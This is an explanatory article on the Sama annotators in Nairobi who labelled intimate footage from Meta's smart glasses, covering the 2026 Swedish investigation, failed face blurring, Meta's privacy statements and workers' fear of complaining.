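# Working conditions of Sama annotators who labelled Meta smart-glasses footage in Nairobi

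## Sama, Meta's smart glasses and the Swedish investigation

The company Sama employed people in Nairobi, Kenya, to label data for artificial intelligence systems. On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published accounts by Sama workers who had labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses. The workers said the clips showed nudity, sex and bank cards. They said they had to label whatever came up on their screens, and that anyone who asked questions was "gone".

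Meta ended the contract soon afterwards, and in April Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 Nairobi staff, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November the company was liquidating, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

### A company with a social mission

Sama began in 2008 as a social enterprise for low-income communities, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. The company, known for years as Samasource, trained and hired young people from Kibera, a very large informal settlement in Nairobi. Reporters at Coda Story describe Kibera as the birthplace of the model of recruiting technology workers from the poorest districts, which is called impact sourcing. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, define impact sourcing as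 employing disadvantaged people at outsourcing centres to reduce poverty and create secure jobs. They did fieldwork at three of Sama's East African centres and count the company among the pioneers of the model.

Foundations helped fund the idea. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its Kenyan work between 2009 and 2015, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), a critical history by a development writer who admits to having believed the pitch. Samasource planned for workers to learn skills, leave for something better within about two years, and make room for the next group. In 2017 it told an audience in New York that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Its clients seem to have cared less about the social impact, which they described to researchers as "the cherry on top".

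Sama's own figures on former workers are too incomplete to show whether its training and jobs left them better off. An outside audit in 2016 found that only 32% of the sampled alumni had completed the follow-up survey. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a much better test, whose results Vota also reports. Among 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's introductory AI course, they randomly assigned who got the course and who also got a referral to a job at Sama's delivery centre. Those who got both had monthly earnings 37% higher than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. For women, the gain in earnings was 60%. Those who got the course without the referral were no better off after two and a half years.

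So the benefit seems to have come from access to the job, and hardly at all from the training. That counts in Sama's favour as an employer. It also means that Sama annotators had something substantial to lose, which is relevant to workers' accounts of being afraid to complain. Vota points out that the trial ran while a large client contract had Sama hiring, so it does not show what happens when a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

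Sama had its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in Sameer Business Park, on the road from Nairobi's airport, according to 404 Media. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* (2026) calls it a Kenyan outsourcing firm, which is less accurate. An American television report, transcribed in Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, said Sama had over 3,000 workers in Kenya, a figure that predates the glasses story. The company also operated in Uganda and India.

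Meta had been a client since 2017, when it first hired Sama to label data. According to Vota, about 1,500 staff did that work. Sama also moderated content for Facebook, reviewing users' posts to decide whether they broke the platform's rules, until it left that business in 2023 after facing lawsuits.

### Outsourcing and data annotation

An outsourcing firm hires, pays and supervises workers who carry out tasks for a client. The client decides what the task is, and in this case its software also sent out the queue of clips and transcripts. This arrangement is common, and it is useful for a client that needs a thousand people for a project of uncertain length. But because the client chose the clips and the outsourcing firm employed the annotators, it isn't obvious who should hear an objection to a clip, or who has the power to act on it.

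Data annotation is the labelling of images, video, speech or text by hand, so that developers can use the result to train or test an AI system. In a photograph of a street, for example, an annotator may have to label every car, cyclist, pedestrian and traffic light by drawing a tight box around it and picking its name from a list. The software stores each box as a set of coordinates with a label. During training, the model receives the photograph without the annotations and produces its own boxes and names. The training procedure measures how far these are from the annotator's and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, repeating the process across many photographs. Developers keep some labelled photographs out of training and use them afterwards to test the model.

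Labelling video means repeating the work on each frame, because things move. *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a magazine feature, describes a Nairobi graduate who labelled footage for self-driving cars frame by frame, marking every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. A clip lasting several seconds took him eight hours.

The slowness matters to the complaints from Nairobi because annotators have to look closely at a clip to draw accurate boxes, even if they dislike what it shows. The Sama workers drew boxes and labelled objects as just described, and also checked transcriptions and reviewed quality, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. Checking transcriptions was part of the work because the glasses have to handle spoken questions as well as pictures.

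### The glasses

Meta's smart glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Ban or Oakley frames but have a camera and microphones built in. The wearer can record what is in view, or say "Hey Meta" and ask a voice assistant about it. TechMoran's *Meta Smart Glasses Raise Privacy Concerns, Reveal Hidden Workforce in Kenya* lists live translation and object recognition among the features that depend on captured images, video and audio. A wearer who looks at a street sign abroad and asks what it means sends the system a picture and a spoken question. If the answer is wrong, a person can check the transcript and the image and tell the developers whether the assistant misheard the question or misread the sign.

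Many wearers probably don't realise how far their footage travels. The Swedish reporters visited ten eyewear shops in Sweden, where many of the staff believed that all data stayed in the app on the customer's phone. According to Help Net Security, the reporters' own tests showed otherwise. The coverage is less clear about how much choice wearers have. Fortune (2026) attributed the footage to users who opt into sharing data for AI training, but WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) reported the investigation's claim that users cannot disable the AI feature behind the collection. The two accounts may describe different settings. Either way, an annotator in Nairobi had no obvious means of telling whether the person who recorded a clip had agreed to let others view it.

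The glasses quickly went from a niche product to a mass one. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026), the annual statement of the eyewear group behind Ray-Ban, reports more than seven million pairs sold in 2025. Its *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) gave a figure of two million since the launch. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two million covers Ray-Ban Meta glasses from October 2023 to February 2025, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025*, while the seven million includes Oakley models. Still, sales in 2025 alone were more than triple those of the whole period before. Revenue from the glasses nearly doubled again in the second quarter of 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Essilux*. More wearers presumably meant more footage, though sales figures don't show how much of it people viewed.

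### How the reporters worked

Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom share the byline. Lepapa is a Kenyan freelance investigative reporter whom the Media Council of Kenya named Journalist of the Year for an investigation of the country's surrogacy industry, according to the Reuters Institute. Lindblom works for Göteborgs-Posten and has written a book about how delivery companies with gig workers have come to resemble technology firms. *Avslöjandet gav eko över hela världen* (Wiklander, 2026), an article in a Swedish magazine for investigative journalists, reports that the three journalists had gone to Kenya to look into something else and found a bigger story there. This makes it somewhat less likely that they picked their witnesses to fit a story about glasses they already had in mind.

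Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) reproduces the opening of the published account, a meeting at the top of a Nairobi hotel with a nervous man who could "lose everything" if his employer learns he is there. The workers were bound by confidentiality agreements, and all of them spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals.

The reporters interviewed more than thirty Sama employees at various levels of the company. Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026), which relied on a machine translation of the Swedish text, reports that they included "several people" who annotated video, images or speech for Meta's AI systems, and that some of those interviewed had worked on projects other than the glasses. The widely repeated figure of thirty is therefore not a count of people who had watched intimate videos,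 and there is no published count of how many had handled glasses footage.

Former Meta employees in the United States were the second set of sources. Some had seen live annotation for several Meta projects and could describe the process from the client's side. They said that software automatically blurs faces in the material, but annotators said that faces sometimes stayed visible. When the reporters raised this with one of the former Meta employees, that person said the algorithms sometimes miss faces, particularly in difficult light. This is strong corroboration without the clips themselves, because it came from someone outside the Nairobi office and explained why the blurring can fail.

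The reporters asked Meta where the reviewed images came from, what kept sensitive material away from annotators and how the company audited its subcontractors. According to Help Net Security, a spokesperson in London replied after two months with a written statement that did not directly address the questions. The publication date implies that Meta had received the first questions by the end of December 2025.

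### How far the testimony goes

Anonymous witnesses are no longer the only source for the claim that contractors review users' content. According to WeeTracker, Meta told The Telegraph that contractors sometimes review content that users share with its AI, after filtering. Meta also warns users in its policies of possible "human review", meaning that people, including contractors, may look at what they share. The remaining dispute is over what got past the filter and how Sama treated the people who saw it.

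The testimony is fairly strong evidence that some intimate clips reached annotators, because several people described the same kinds of scene and a former insider explained how the protections could fail. It is weak evidence of how often this happened. The reporters never saw the material that Sama's workers handled or entered the area where they handled it, and the office cameras and restrictions on recording devices made it hard for workers to bring out proof. A clip of someone undressing might have turned up every hour or once a month. Interviews can give a rough impression of the frequency, but only Meta or Sama could supply a rate.

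Working conditions are even harder to establish. Annotators can reliably describe the clips in their own queues, their supervisors' instructions and their own fear, but they are much less reliable on company policy. One worker's remark that people who ask questions are "gone" is direct evidence that the worker believed this, and such a belief can keep a whole floor quiet whether or not it is true. To show that Sama dismissed someone for objecting, one would want a name, a date and preferably a letter, but anonymity removes these details.

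The workers who spoke to reporters may not have been typical. People who found the work upsetting had more reason to take the risk than people who didn't mind it, which would make the interviews more negative than the views of the workforce as a whole. But fear of dismissal may have kept some of the worst-treated workers from talking, and it's hard to say which effect was larger. The reporters didn't choose the interviewees at random. They did more than thirty interviews, which is a lot for a newspaper investigation but few compared with the 1,108 people who received redundancy notices.

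### When it came out

Some accounts misdate the investigation. Speak's *Kenyan Workers Training Meta’s AI Glasses Report Viewing Users’ Intimate Moments*, for instance, places it in March 2026. The newspapers published it on 27 February, the date TechCabal gives, and Fortune also places it in late February. The mistake probably arose because most readers outside Sweden heard the story only in March, when TechCabal and WeeTracker carried it on the 4th, Ars Technica on the 5th and Daring Fireball on the 9th. The few days' difference matters because the sequence of events is in dispute. Sama issued its redundancy notices on 16 April, 48 days after publication, and this short gap is one reason people suspect that the workers lost their jobs because some of them had talked.

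## What the annotators had to watch and label

In TechCabal's retelling, one Sama worker described a clip in which a man put his glasses down on a bedside table. His wife then came into the room and undressed, presumably unaware that the camera was on. The clip went through several steps to reach an annotator in Nairobi, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### From the glasses to the queue

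The glasses captured footage only when the camera was on. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* reports that Meta began letting wearers ask the assistant questions about pictures in early 2024. At first, wearers had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question, and the glasses took a single still picture to answer it. Late that year, Meta changed the software to infer from the question whether it needs a picture, so wearers could simply say "Hey Meta, translate this menu." The change made the glasses easier to use, but it also made accidental pictures more likely, because glasses that mistake another sound for "Hey Meta" may now take a picture that nobody asked for.

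Wearers in the United States and Canada also have Live AI, a mode that can capture video during a continuous conversation with the assistant. The bedside clip was almost certainly video, since one frame can't show somebody walking in and then undressing. It could have come from a Live AI session that the man forgot to end, or from an ordinary recording that he later shared with the assistant, perhaps without watching it first. It isn't clear from the published accounts which it was, so how this clip reached the assistant is an inference, although the general mechanism is well established.

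The evidence for the upload to Meta's servers is stronger. TechCabal reports that tests cited in the Swedish investigation indicated that many of the AI features need a connection to those servers. Engadget's *Meta hit with a class action lawsuit over smart glasses' privacy claims* adds that the images the glasses process for features like Live AI don't appear in the phone's camera roll. If the bedside clip came from Live AI, the man probably had no copy of it, and so no easy way to find out what the camera had recorded.

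Only a portion of the assistant's responses go to contractors, according to UploadVR. Meta hasn't explained how it picks them, so it's unclear how well the workers' impressions reflect everyday use. If Meta samples at random, accidental pictures should be about as common in the queue as they are in everyday use. If it favours cases where the assistant did badly, pictures sent without a real question would likely be picked, and annotators would see a higher share of accidents.

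Meta says it filters the material before anyone reviews it, and former Meta employees described software that blurs faces. The remaining material then enters the review queue. This part of the process is well documented, since annotators, former Meta employees and Meta all describe it.

An annotator then labels the clip and somebody checks the labels. Help Net Security lists quality assurance among the workers' tasks, but it is unclear how the checks worked for glasses footage. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* describes the process Meta built for SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in pictures. AI models suggest the outline of each object, and human and AI annotators review and correct the suggestions. The Decoder offers SAM 3 as an example of how annotation is changing and does not show that Sama used the same process for the glasses footage.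 If Sama used a similar one, its staff would have corrected more outlines than they drew.

Whether the bedside clip was used to train a model is unknown. One worker told the reporters that Meta "has that type of content in its databases", which is a reasonable conclusion from seeing it in Meta's queue, but annotators can't see what the client does with their labels. According to The Decoder, the former Meta employees said that sensitive data isn't supposed to be used for training. Meta may have discarded such clips later, or used them despite the rule after the filter failed.

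### Which recordings could reach Nairobi

Some accounts claim that Meta collects much more footage than this. *Meta's Ray-Bans allegedly record your private moments* (Blaze Media, 2026) said that Meta was secretly recording and saving everything its users see, and attributed the claim to Sama. Mercy Mutemi, who leads the Kenyan campaign group The Oversight Lab, wrote in a complaint to Kenya's privacy regulator that Meta harvests "whatever the Meta glasses are recording", according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation. The workers' testimony doesn't support either claim, because they described what was in their queues and couldn't see how much footage had stayed on phones.

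According to *Incident 1418* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Sama received media and transcripts from interactions with the AI. This description of the scope is roughly accurate, since the scope depends on whether the assistant was involved.

| What happens | Is there a copy in the camera roll? | Can a contractor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer takes an ordinary photo or video and keeps it | Yes | No, according to UploadVR and Meta |
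| The wearer shares that photo or video with Meta AI | Yes | Sometimes |
| The wearer asks about what is in view, or runs Live AI | No, according to Engadget | Sometimes |
| The glasses mishear "Hey Meta" and take a picture | Presumably not | Sometimes, according to UploadVR |

The top row relies largely on Meta's own account of its product, which explains one kind of clip less well than the others. Some of the footage reportedly showed wearers recording themselves having sex. People who do that on purpose would normally use the ordinary recording function, whose output is supposed to stay on the phone. They may have shared the video with the assistant later or had Live AI running, or the annotators may have mistaken an accidental recording for a deliberate one. Ordinary recordings may also have sometimes leaked into the queue, though there is no direct evidence of this.

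CPO Magazine found that the glasses' privacy policy bars sending deliberately recorded videos off the device without permission. For assistant features such as Live AI, the policy lets Meta use images for "training purposes" but does not specify whether people will look at them.

Some reports say wearers can opt in and others say they have no way out, perhaps because each describes only part of the terms. According to The Decoder, Meta keeps voice recordings for product improvement only if the user actively consents. But the assistant has to process speech, text, images and sometimes video to work, Meta can share that data with third parties, and users can't turn the processing off. A wearer who never uses the assistant should send Meta little data, except occasionally by accident.

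Another source of confusion is that some men have used the glasses to film women secretly and post the footage. Nation discusses one such case alongside the complaint about Sama. These men published the footage themselves, so it would have become public even if Meta had employed no annotators.

### Labelling objects and checking answers

Sama's work for the glasses consisted of two rather different jobs.

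One of the annotators' tasks was to label what the camera saw. In the bedside clip, an annotator presumably had to draw boxes around the bed, the lamp, the door and the woman, and keep each box on its object as the picture changed. The Decoder reports that workers also described and categorised objects.

Intimate footage adds very little to this kind of training, because annotators label a bedside lamp the same way whether or not somebody is undressing next to it. Meta would probably have lost little by discarding every clip that showed a naked person, provided its software could find them, so it is unlikely that Meta wanted the intimate footage. More plausibly, the clips arrived with everything else and the filter didn't catch them.

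The workers also reviewed transcripts, pictures and video to judge whether the assistant had responded appropriately, according to Gript, an Irish news site. UploadVR describes contractors rating responses for usefulness or accuracy. One of its sample questions is "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" A reviewer needs the transcript of the question, the picture and the answer to judge the reply, because the assistant may have misheard the question or named the wrong species. It may also have named the right species but been unhelpful, for instance by giving only a Latin name to someone who wanted to know whether the plant was safe for a cat.

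Reviewing an exchange about a houseplant is harmless. When a user asks about a crime or makes a sexual request, the reviewer has to read the request and the reply closely, and probably has to decide whether the assistant should have answered at all. Blurring doesn't protect the reviewer in these cases because the disturbing part is in the words.

Annotators did a different job from content moderators, although several reports mix them up. Moderators review posts, which a platform can remove if they break its rules, whereas the glasses annotators labelled private material that nobody had posted and that they had no power to take down. Nation calls the glasses workers moderators and sets their complaint beside the memories of Naftali Wambalo, who moderated content for Facebook and describes images of child abuse and killing. Those images came from Sama's earlier moderation work. The accounts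 from the glasses project mostly describe nudity, sex, money and private conversations.

### What workers said they saw

Much of the footage was dull, such as the ordinary household scenes TechCabal mentions. The most widely quoted worker said "we see everything", from living rooms to naked bodies. Workers reported seeing people use the toilet, come out of bathrooms naked, change clothes and have sex. Some wearers had watched pornography with the glasses on, so annotators saw it too. The footage also showed bank cards.

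One worker doubted that the people in the bathroom and undressing clips knew about the camera, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". That is a fair inference about the woman in the bedside clip, and about someone who wears the glasses into a bathroom and sets off the assistant by mistake. Wearers who filmed themselves having sex, however, probably knew they were recording but didn't expect a stranger to watch.

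The bank cards may belong with those cases. UploadVR describes people holding up sensitive documents and cards, perhaps so that the assistant would read out or translate the text. These wearers chose to show the text to a machine, but many would be surprised to learn that a person might read it later. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, reports that annotators saw credit card numbers as well as financial documents, so the details were apparently legible in some clips.

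The transcripts got much less attention than the videos. According to The Decoder, workers said they came across conversations about crimes and protests as well as sexual content, and one said "it can be very dark things as well". These accounts don't show whether the users were confessing something, asking for help, or testing what the assistant would say.

The Oversight Lab's complaint contains a similar list. Nation reports that the workers said they had to label explicit sexual content, bank details, pornography and disturbing communication between users and Meta AI. This is useful support, particularly for the conversations, which most of the coverage left out, but it isn't fully independent. The workers behind the complaint may have been among those who talked to the Swedish reporters, whose investigation was already public when the complaint was made.

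### How the blurring failed

Meta's automatic blurring covers number plates as well as faces, according to UploadVR. Programs of this kind usually use a detection model to estimate which parts of the picture contain a face, then blur those parts until nobody can recognise the person. If the model misses a face, that face stays unblurred.

One of the former employees blamed difficult light in particular. Such light leaves less contrast between a face and its surroundings, which makes the software more likely to miss the face. Bedrooms are often dim, so the software probably worked worst in some of the places where people most wanted it to work.

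Video makes the problem harder. Suppose the software performs well and finds a face in 99 frames out of 100. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so about three of them would still show the face. Those frames would tend to be close together, because a face that is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. An annotator working through the clip frame by frame could hardly avoid seeing the face, though a casual viewer might miss it because three frames last only a tenth of a second.

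Even perfect face blurring would have left most of the reported material in the queue, because the annotators' main complaint was about what the people were doing. Naked bodies would still have been visible, and someone who knows the couple could perhaps have recognised the bedroom. To keep such clips away from workers, Meta would have needed a separate filter that detects nudity or sex and removes the whole clip. The former employees said sensitive data isn't supposed to go into training, which suggests that Meta had some rule of this sort, but they described no software that enforced it.

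Later accounts made the failure sound more complete than the workers had. Help Net Security reported that the anonymisation "does not always work as intended" and that faces were sometimes visible. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote that it "frequently fails", and TechCabal wrote that reviewers sift "raw, unfiltered data". If the data had been unfiltered, the annotators would have had no reason to talk about faces that were only sometimes visible, and the former employees would have had no blurring to explain. The testimony suggests that Meta did anonymise footage and that the process sometimes failed, but there is too little of it to show that failures were frequent.

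Sama said it was not aware of workflows with sexual or objectionable content, or in which faces or sensitive content were "continually unblurred", in Nation's wording, and that it would continue to investigate. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Meta passed on this denial after contacting Sama. The denial does not cover faces that were only sometimes visible, which is what workers had described, so both sides could be right about the blurring.

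Sama's answer about sexual content is harder to reconcile with the testimony. If "workflow" means a type of project, Sama could truthfully say that it ran none devoted to sexual material, even though such clips turned up in ordinary projects. But several of its employees contradicted it if the word covers any work that included a sexual clip. Sama employed the annotators and checked their labels, so it was in a good position to find out, which makes "not aware" a fairly weak answer.

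### Meta's reply

Meta has acknowledged that people review some of what the glasses capture, and its main defence is that it told users so. Its AI terms allow it to review users' interactions with its AI, including conversations and messages, through review that is "automated or manual (human)". MediaPost's *Meta Sued For Using Smart Glasses To Collect X-Rated User Content* points out that the clause doesn't mention video. The clause is probably broad enough to cover a question about a picture, but a buyer who reads about conversations and messages probably won't expect a stranger to watch footage from their bedroom.

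What else Meta disclosed is disputed. The company told Gript that its use of contractors is "stated in our Privacy Policy". Engadget found no specific mention of human contractors there, while CPO Magazine found a very brief mention of possible human review in the UK version. Help Net Security reported that the policies also omit where the reviews take place. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought a close reading of the policy would find no explicit denial of human review. That may help Meta in the consumer lawsuit it faces, but it doesn't plainly tell people about the practice.

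Meta told Engadget in March that photos and videos stay on the device until the wearer chooses to share them with Meta or anyone else. It said that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, to improve the product, and that it takes steps to filter the data to protect privacy and "help prevent identifying information from being reviewed". The version Gript received was firmer about the filter, stating that the data "is first filtered". Both versions are compatible with a filter that misses things, though Meta comes closer to admitting this in the one it gave Engadget.

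*Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses content* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reports Meta's position that contractors review only what users choose to share. This covers more than picking a photo and sending it to someone, which is how most people would understand "share". Engadget explains that nobody can use the assistant's camera features without sending Meta images of their surroundings, so asking about a street sign counts as sharing. A picture that the glasses took because they misheard a word would apparently also count, although the wearer chose nothing. By September Meta's wording was plainer, and a spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data".

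Meta's claim about consent is also weak, because at best it covers only the wearer. In April the company described users' photos and videos as private and referred to "clear user consent", according to a shortened quotation in Gadget Review's *Meta Fires Contractors Who Exposed Ray-Ban Glasses Privacy Scandal*. The woman in the bedside clip had not accepted Meta's terms for her husband's glasses. Even wearers may not understand what they have agreed to. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy organisation None Of Your Business, told the Swedish reporters that users may not realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant.

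Meta's stated safeguards for other people who are filmed are a light on the front of the frame and terms that make users responsible for respecting others' privacy. UploadVR confirms that the light always comes on when the glasses capture images, but it only warns people who notice it and know what it means. Barnes & Thornburg cite a BBC investigation into secret filming with the glasses, in which none of the women interviewed had noticed the light. The BBC also found online videos showing how to cover or disable it.

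Meta is right that the practice is common. UploadVR notes that Amazon, Google and Apple have all used contractors to review what people say to their assistants. In 2019, newspapers reported that reviewers had heard intimate conversations from people's homes. Apple responded by making review of Siri recordings opt-in, and Google lets Gemini users opt out. When UploadVR compared them, Meta AI offered neither option. Industry practice explains why Meta used reviewers, but not why its users had less choice. The camera in smart glasses also captures a good deal that a smart speaker can't.

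The reporters asked Meta where the images came from, what safeguards were in place, whether private recordings from countries such as Sweden could be shown to workers abroad, how it informs users, and how long it stores voice and video. Meta replied after two months, describing how data moves from the glasses to the phone app and referring them to the terms and the privacy policy. In later statements, it partly answered the question about safeguards by mentioning the filter, but did not say how often it fails. It also gave no storage period and did not explain how it audits its subcontractors. For the annotators, the audits mattered most, because a working audit could have alerted Meta to intimate clips in the queue without any worker having to complain.

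## Why workers said they could not refuse or complain

One annotator told the Swedish newspapers that workers understood they were looking at somebody's private life but were "just expected to carry out the work" and not to question it. "If you start asking questions, you are gone," the worker said. This account, which Help Net Security quotes in full, is the main evidence for the allegation that Sama's staff could not refuse clips or complain about them.

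### What the worker claimed

The worker was talking about asking questions, which is milder than refusing to label a clip or making a formal complaint. Anyone who thought they could lose their job for asking a question would presumably have thought refusing was at least as risky, so the remark indirectly supports the broader claim that workers could not refuse or complain. But it includes no example of anyone refusing a clip, or of how a supervisor responded.

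"Gone" is vague too. Sama might have dismissed the person, moved them to another project or let a short contract run out. Any of these would probably have taught colleagues to keep quiet. The worker was also giving a general warning rather than describing a specific event, and may have seen a colleague leave after asking about a clip or picked up the idea from office talk.

PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) says, in paraphrase, that some workers felt unable to refuse assignments. It makes no claim about Sama's rules.

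Later accounts went further. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* states that workers had no mechanism to flag footage they believed the glasses had captured without consent, and no authority to refuse the work without risking their jobs. Both claims may be true, but they are about how the workplace was set up, while the workers quoted described only what they expected to happen. The same article says that nobody anonymised the footage before review, but annotators described blurring that sometimes failed, which is a reason to be cautious about the article's other strong statements.

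WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (April 2026) reports that workers talked to newspapers and that Sama later made 1,108 people redundant, including many who had not. The headline could give the impression that annotators lost their jobs for reporting clips to their managers. Whether Meta ended the contract in retaliation is a separate question from whether Sama used to dismiss people who objected to clips.

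There appears to be no public account of Sama dismissing a named annotator for objecting to glasses footage, or even an unnamed one on a known date. Before April, workers' fear of losing their jobs could easily explain this. It explains less now, because more than a thousand people have since lost their jobs and a campaign group has been advising them. If Sama had often dismissed people for asking questions, somebody would probably have come forward with a dismissal letter by now. The lack of such accounts makes frequent dismissals somewhat less likely, but it doesn't rule them out, because confidentiality agreements usually outlast the job and former staff may still want a reference.

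The best-known dismissal at Sama was on a different project. Daniel Motaung, who moderated content for Facebook, lost his job in 2019 after organising a strike over pay and conditions and trying to form a union. He says Sama fired him for organising, while Sama cited misconduct. His case later became international news, so the annotators could well have known about it. That would have made the warning about questions believable, even though leading a strike is very different from asking a team leader about a clip.

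Other former moderators have made a similar accusation in a lawsuit for 3.6 billion shillings. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that an employee code-named MAE accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who does not comply. This is one side's claim, and it concerns moderation. It suggests that workers outside the glasses project also believed they could not refuse or complain, but it can't show what happened to the glasses annotators.

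### Whether anyone could skip a clip

Labelling programs often have a skip button for clips that are corrupted or too dark to label. Label Studio, a widely used open-source program, has one. When an annotator skips a clip, the program typically records the skip and either sets the clip aside or offers it to someone else. Some programs also let annotators flag a clip and give a reason, such as nudity, so that a supervisor or the client can remove it from the queue.

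If an annotator skips the clip of the woman undressing by the bed and the software passes it to someone else, the first annotator avoids labelling it, but another person sees the woman undressing. If flagging the clip removes it for good, that protects both the annotator and the woman, and gives the developers an example of what their filter missed.

The workers' published testimony doesn't show whether the glasses project had a button for skipping clips or one for complaining about them, but it gives some idea of who could have added one. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) quotes a former Sama employee, under the pseudonym Grace, who said that everything ran on Meta's software and apps and that Sama added only time tracking. If so, Sama couldn't have added a skip button without Meta. It could still have told team leaders to accept refusals, collected complaints about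 clips, and sent them to Meta.

A skip button would have helped only if workers could use it without being penalised. Kings Korodi, who co-founded the Nairobi advocacy group Techworker Community Africa, told Arends that productivity metrics and accuracy scores affect data workers' income and their chances of keeping their jobs. He was describing the industry in general. Suppose an annotator spends twenty minutes drawing boxes on a clip before somebody in it undresses. If the software gives no credit for unfinished clips, skipping it means losing credit for twenty minutes of work. An annotator who was already behind for the shift would probably carry on, and could honestly say that refusing was impossible even with a skip button on the screen.

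Workers could also talk to counsellors provided by Sama. Grace said these counsellors had lunch with top management. They may still have kept what workers told them confidential, but an annotator who had seen them with managers might have hesitated to say that a clip was upsetting, especially if the annotator was likely to be asked next whether they could keep doing the job.

### Confidentiality agreements and the phone ban

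The Next Web reported that Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements, which discouraged workers from talking publicly about what they reviewed. Such agreements normally restrict disclosure to outsiders and wouldn't stop an annotator from telling a supervisor that a clip of a naked stranger shouldn't be in the queue. They therefore don't by themselves explain why workers felt unable to complain inside the company.

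A strict confidentiality agreement makes it more important that workers can raise concerns inside the company. An annotator who gets no answer from a team leader would ordinarily ask a friend who works elsewhere, a union official or perhaps a journalist. Under such an agreement, each of those conversations carries some risk, and many workers will not know where the legal limit lies. If they also believe that asking questions in the office is dangerous, they have nobody to ask.

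The office security worked in a similar way, though with much better reason. Workers described cameras in the office and restrictions on bringing in devices that can record. Help Net Security reports that the aim was to prevent leaks, and that some workers had seen material that could cause enormous scandals if it got out. Someone who photographs a screen with a phone leaves no trace in the client's software, and nobody can get the picture back once it is online. Keeping phones out was therefore at least as much in the interest of the woman in the bedside clip as in Meta's.

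Any responsible company handling this footage would have banned phones, and lifting the ban would have made things worse for the people filmed. Sama's ban is therefore not a sign that it had something to hide.

The phone ban rightly prevented annotators from keeping pictures of objectionable clips, but it also prevented them from keeping copies of supervisors' messages ordering them to label those clips. If a worker and the company later disagree, the worker has only their memory, while the company has the messages, software logs and camera footage. Sama could have reduced this imbalance without allowing phones, for instance by giving every complaint a reference number that the worker could write down and take home. It isn't known whether Sama did anything like this.

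### What workers stood to lose

Poverty made these pressures much stronger. Asia, a former Sama worker, took the job after graduating into a bad labour market, with a child who had lymphatic cancer and a loan of about $17,000 for the treatment. Green Social Thought carries Asia's account of working on various Meta projects, describing videos and drawing boxes around faces for about $240 a month. The loan equalled nearly six years' pay. "I felt like I didn't have an option," Asia said. The account doesn't establish that Asia worked on the glasses footage, but it shows why somebody might put up with almost anything in the queue.

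Even a small chance of dismissal is a serious threat to someone in that position. Grace earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. If losing the job had meant six months without work, she would have lost 180,000 shillings in pay. For an annotator who faced that loss and thought a question had a 5% chance of leading to dismissal, the expected cost of asking was 9,000 shillings, almost a third of a month's pay, and the only benefit might have been an explanation.

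These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that fear could stop workers from refusing or complaining even if Sama had dismissed few people. A single dismissal would be enough, or a rumour of one, if staff had no good way to check it.

The Next Web notes that the work paid better than most alternatives. Defenders of outsourcing make the same point, and the randomised trial of Sama's job referrals supports them. But a job that is much better than the alternatives also gives the employer more power over the worker, because the worker has more to lose by leaving. Making the job worse would help nobody, so the sensible response is to make it safer to complain.

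### The search for a source

Grace gave the most specific account of a threat, describing the weeks after the newspapers published. "After the exposé, they started looking for people who could have leaked the information," Grace told Arends. Grace recalled the message to staff as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you".

Grace had worked for Sama for more than ten years and was still there when the search supposedly took place, so the account is first-hand and comes from somebody who knew the company well. But Grace is anonymous and had just lost a job, and is the only worker quoted on the search, although several coworkers spoke about the end of the contract. The quotation doesn't identify who made the threat or whether they made it to a whole shift or a few people. "Deal with you" might have meant dismissal, a lawsuit or nothing specific.

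Sama quite likely tried to find out which employees had spoken to reporters. More than thirty had done so, Sama had promised a client confidentiality, and almost any company would have looked for them. It would also have had a legitimate worry, because a worker willing to describe clips might have been willing to copy them. But the reporters never saw any footage, so the workers had passed on only descriptions of clips and of their own working conditions. A manager trying to protect the people in the footage could have asked whether any clip had left the building, whereas threatening whoever had talked would mainly have protected the companies.

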